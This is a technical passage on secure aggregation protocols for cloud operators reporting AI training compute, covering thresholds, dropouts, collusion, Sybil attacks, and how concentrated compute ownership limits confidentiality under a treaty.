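An honest-but-curious aggregator doesn't send out conflicting lists, so the condition 2t > n + c is unnecessary. Bonawitz and colleagues' proof then requires only that there be fewer than t colluders. The total must still cover two honest operators, so the minimum is

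n ≥ d + c + 2.

This is no improvement for groups that prepare for at most one dropout, which get protection against a cheating aggregator without needing more operators. But seven operators that prepare for two dropouts can withstand three colluders instead of two, and ten that prepare for four dropouts can withstand four colluders instead of one.

Zhu and colleagues require the operators who answer to outnumber the colluders, which gives a slightly lower minimum of d + c + 1. Their model accepts totals with any number of reports, even one. In that case the total is the report itself, and their definition of secrecy allows the aggregator to learn it because it is the correct result. Operators using such a protocol should refuse to unmask a total with fewer than c + 2 reports. Bonawitz and colleagues' protocol stops on its own if fewer than t masked figures arrive.

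A scheme with independent collectors also needs only d + c + 2 operators. The operators hold no shares of one another's reports, so colluding operators can't help approve a second list. One honest collector can prevent a second list from being approved if it releases only one subtotal per quarter. The scheme needs at least two collectors, or three if it has to survive the loss of one.

The collectors have to enforce the minimum number of reports themselves, because additive shares add up correctly even when only one operator reports. Lapets and colleagues point out that a lone contributor's figure would leak. Their minimum of five employers leaves two honest ones even if three collude with the recipient of the total.

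### Two of seven operators withdraw

Suppose two smaller operators, F and G, join the original five and report 52 and 38 units. The total for all seven is 1,350. After everyone has shared keys, the government of the country where B and F are based leaves the treaty, and both companies stop responding before they send their masked figures. The other five reports add up to

412 + 290 + 118 + 75 + 38 = 933.

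Whether the aggregator gets this total depends on the threshold that the seven operators chose beforehand:

| t | Result after B and F withdraw | Colluders the group can withstand |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 933, even if one more operator misses the last round | 0 |
| 5 | 933, if all five remaining operators answer | 2 |
| 6 | No total | 4 |
| 7 | No total | 5 |

With t = 5, A and C could collude with the aggregator and subtract their own 702 units from the total. They would learn that D, E and G reported 231 units between them, but not how much each reported.

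With t = 4, a single accomplice would be enough for the aggregator to get two lists approved, one with D and one without, and so to read D's report. (This attack needs all seven operators to be online, so it would have to take place in a quarter when nobody withdrew.)

With t = 6, the aggregator has to start again with five operators. This delays the total but exposes nothing, as long as nobody answers the abandoned round later.

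The remaining operators need a new threshold for the next quarter. If they kept t = 5, any one of them could block the total by dropping out. With t = 4, they could lose one operator and withstand two colluders. To be able to lose two operators, they would have to set t = 3, and then they could not withstand any collusion.

B and F still hold shares of the others' secrets in the quarter in which they withdrew, so they count as colluders if they pass those shares to the aggregator.

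### How many operators there are

In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can host the training of the most advanced models. They expect the cost of chips, maintenance and energy to keep the number low. To detect developers that split up or disguise a training run to avoid regulation, they propose that cloud companies report large jobs to one another or to a central body, which is easier with only a few companies.

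Seferis and Fist say the precise number of operators isn't significant for their purposes, but it is for secure aggregation. If the total must still be computable after two operators drop out, a group of nine can withstand four colluding members, but a group of five can't withstand any.

Ownership is more concentrated than "fewer than ten" might suggest. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that their share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. The estimates measure capacity in "H100-equivalents", which compare each chip's peak speed with that of an Nvidia H100.

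The following figures for the end of 2025 combine Epoch AI's estimates with the company breakdown in Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026). The figures for Meta, xAI and the world come from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

| Owner | Millions of H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Google | about 5 |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 |
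| Amazon | about 2.5 |
| Meta | 2.3 |
| Oracle | just over 1 |
| All Chinese companies | about 1 |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Everyone else | about 4 |
| World | about 20 |

The xAI figure counts chips the company used rather than owned. The world total counts chips sold, including some that were not yet running. All of these figures measure how much computing the chips could do, whereas compute reports would measure how much they did. The shares may also have changed, because the capacity added each quarter is doubling every nine months, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

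Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips under the cloud company that provides them. That roughly matches the rule that whoever runs the chips should report them. Under this rule, OpenAI and Anthropic would hardly count as operators, because they rent almost all their compute.

An American scheme could therefore start with five large operators. With t = 4, it could lose one operator and withstand two colluders. Adding xAI and CoreWeave, a cloud company that supplies OpenAI, would make seven, and the scheme could then lose two operators and still withstand two colluders. Smaller cloud companies would add protection, but the regulator would have to bring them into the scheme.

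### Governments as colluders

A treaty between two states raises a harder problem. If the United States and China each submitted one national figure and both saw the total, each could subtract its own figure and learn the other's. Adding up individual companies' reports instead would hide each company's figure but not the national totals. If the American government knew what its own companies had reported, it could subtract those figures from the treaty total to get China's.

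Governments also make large groups of colluders more likely. Suppose five American and three Chinese companies take part, and each government can order its companies to hand over their secrets. The five American companies then have to count as possible colluders. To withstand five colluders, the eight operators must set t to at least 7. That allows for at most one dropout, so if two companies failed to answer, the group couldn't compute a total.

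If China had only one operator in the treaty, no threshold could hide that operator's report from the American government. A country that wants to keep each company's report confidential therefore needs at least two operators in every total, and more if some of them may be missing. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, so many other countries may have trouble finding two sizeable operators.

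### Operators that add no protection

A company can't make the group safer by reporting through several subsidiaries. Suppose A divides its 412 units among three subsidiaries, and their reports and B's add up to a published total of 777. A's head office knows three of the four reports, so it can subtract 412 and learn that B reported 365.

A company with three reporting subsidiaries already counts as three colluders in the formulas. It is simpler to require one report per parent company and to count parent companies when choosing t.

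Separate companies can also know parts of one another's reports. According to Epoch AI, Meta has signed deals to rent chips from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Microsoft rents some from smaller cloud companies. A company that rents chips knows roughly how much computation it has bought from each provider and can subtract that amount from the total. Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent xAI's entire Colossus 1 data center, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, nearly half of what xAI had at the end of 2025. Anthropic could therefore estimate a large part of xAI's report without anyone's help.

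Invented operators add no protection and can do harm. Suppose D and E are the only real participants, and the aggregator adds three fictional companies that each report zero. D and E believe that five reports protect them, but the aggregator knows that the 193 units belong to D and E. The aggregator can also use the fictional companies to sign false lists and collect the shares sent to them, so they count as colluders.

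Without a reliable register of keys, an aggregator can impersonate every other participant to a single victim, which then sends the aggregator all the shares of its secrets. Bonawitz and colleagues call this a Sybil attack. A public register of keys prevents this impersonation, but it doesn't prove that every registered company is real or independent, so the operators should also check who owns each participant.

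An independent extra participant with nothing to report can make it harder to approve two lists, although its report doesn't help hide the others in the sum. Suppose five operators want to survive two dropouts. On their own, they need t = 3 and can't withstand any colluders. If a trustworthy audit firm joins with a report of zero, there are six participants and t can be 4, so the condition 2t > n + c allows one colluder. Even if the counted set consists of only the audit firm, the colluder and two others, those two are honest operators with real reports. Adding the audit firm can't reduce the number of real operators needed below d + c + 2.

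Even with enough independent operators, the total can't hide the figure of one that is much bigger than the rest. If A reported 1,000 units and four others reported 10 each, the total of 1,040 would be only 4% above A's figure. A competitor that subtracted its own 10 would get within 3%. The five American companies are more evenly matched. Google has about 35% of their combined capacity, so the total would be nearly three times Google's figure. But if Microsoft subtracted its own report, Google would account for almost half of what was left. A separate entry for Google's TPU chips would reveal much more, because Google would probably have contributed most of the computation in it.
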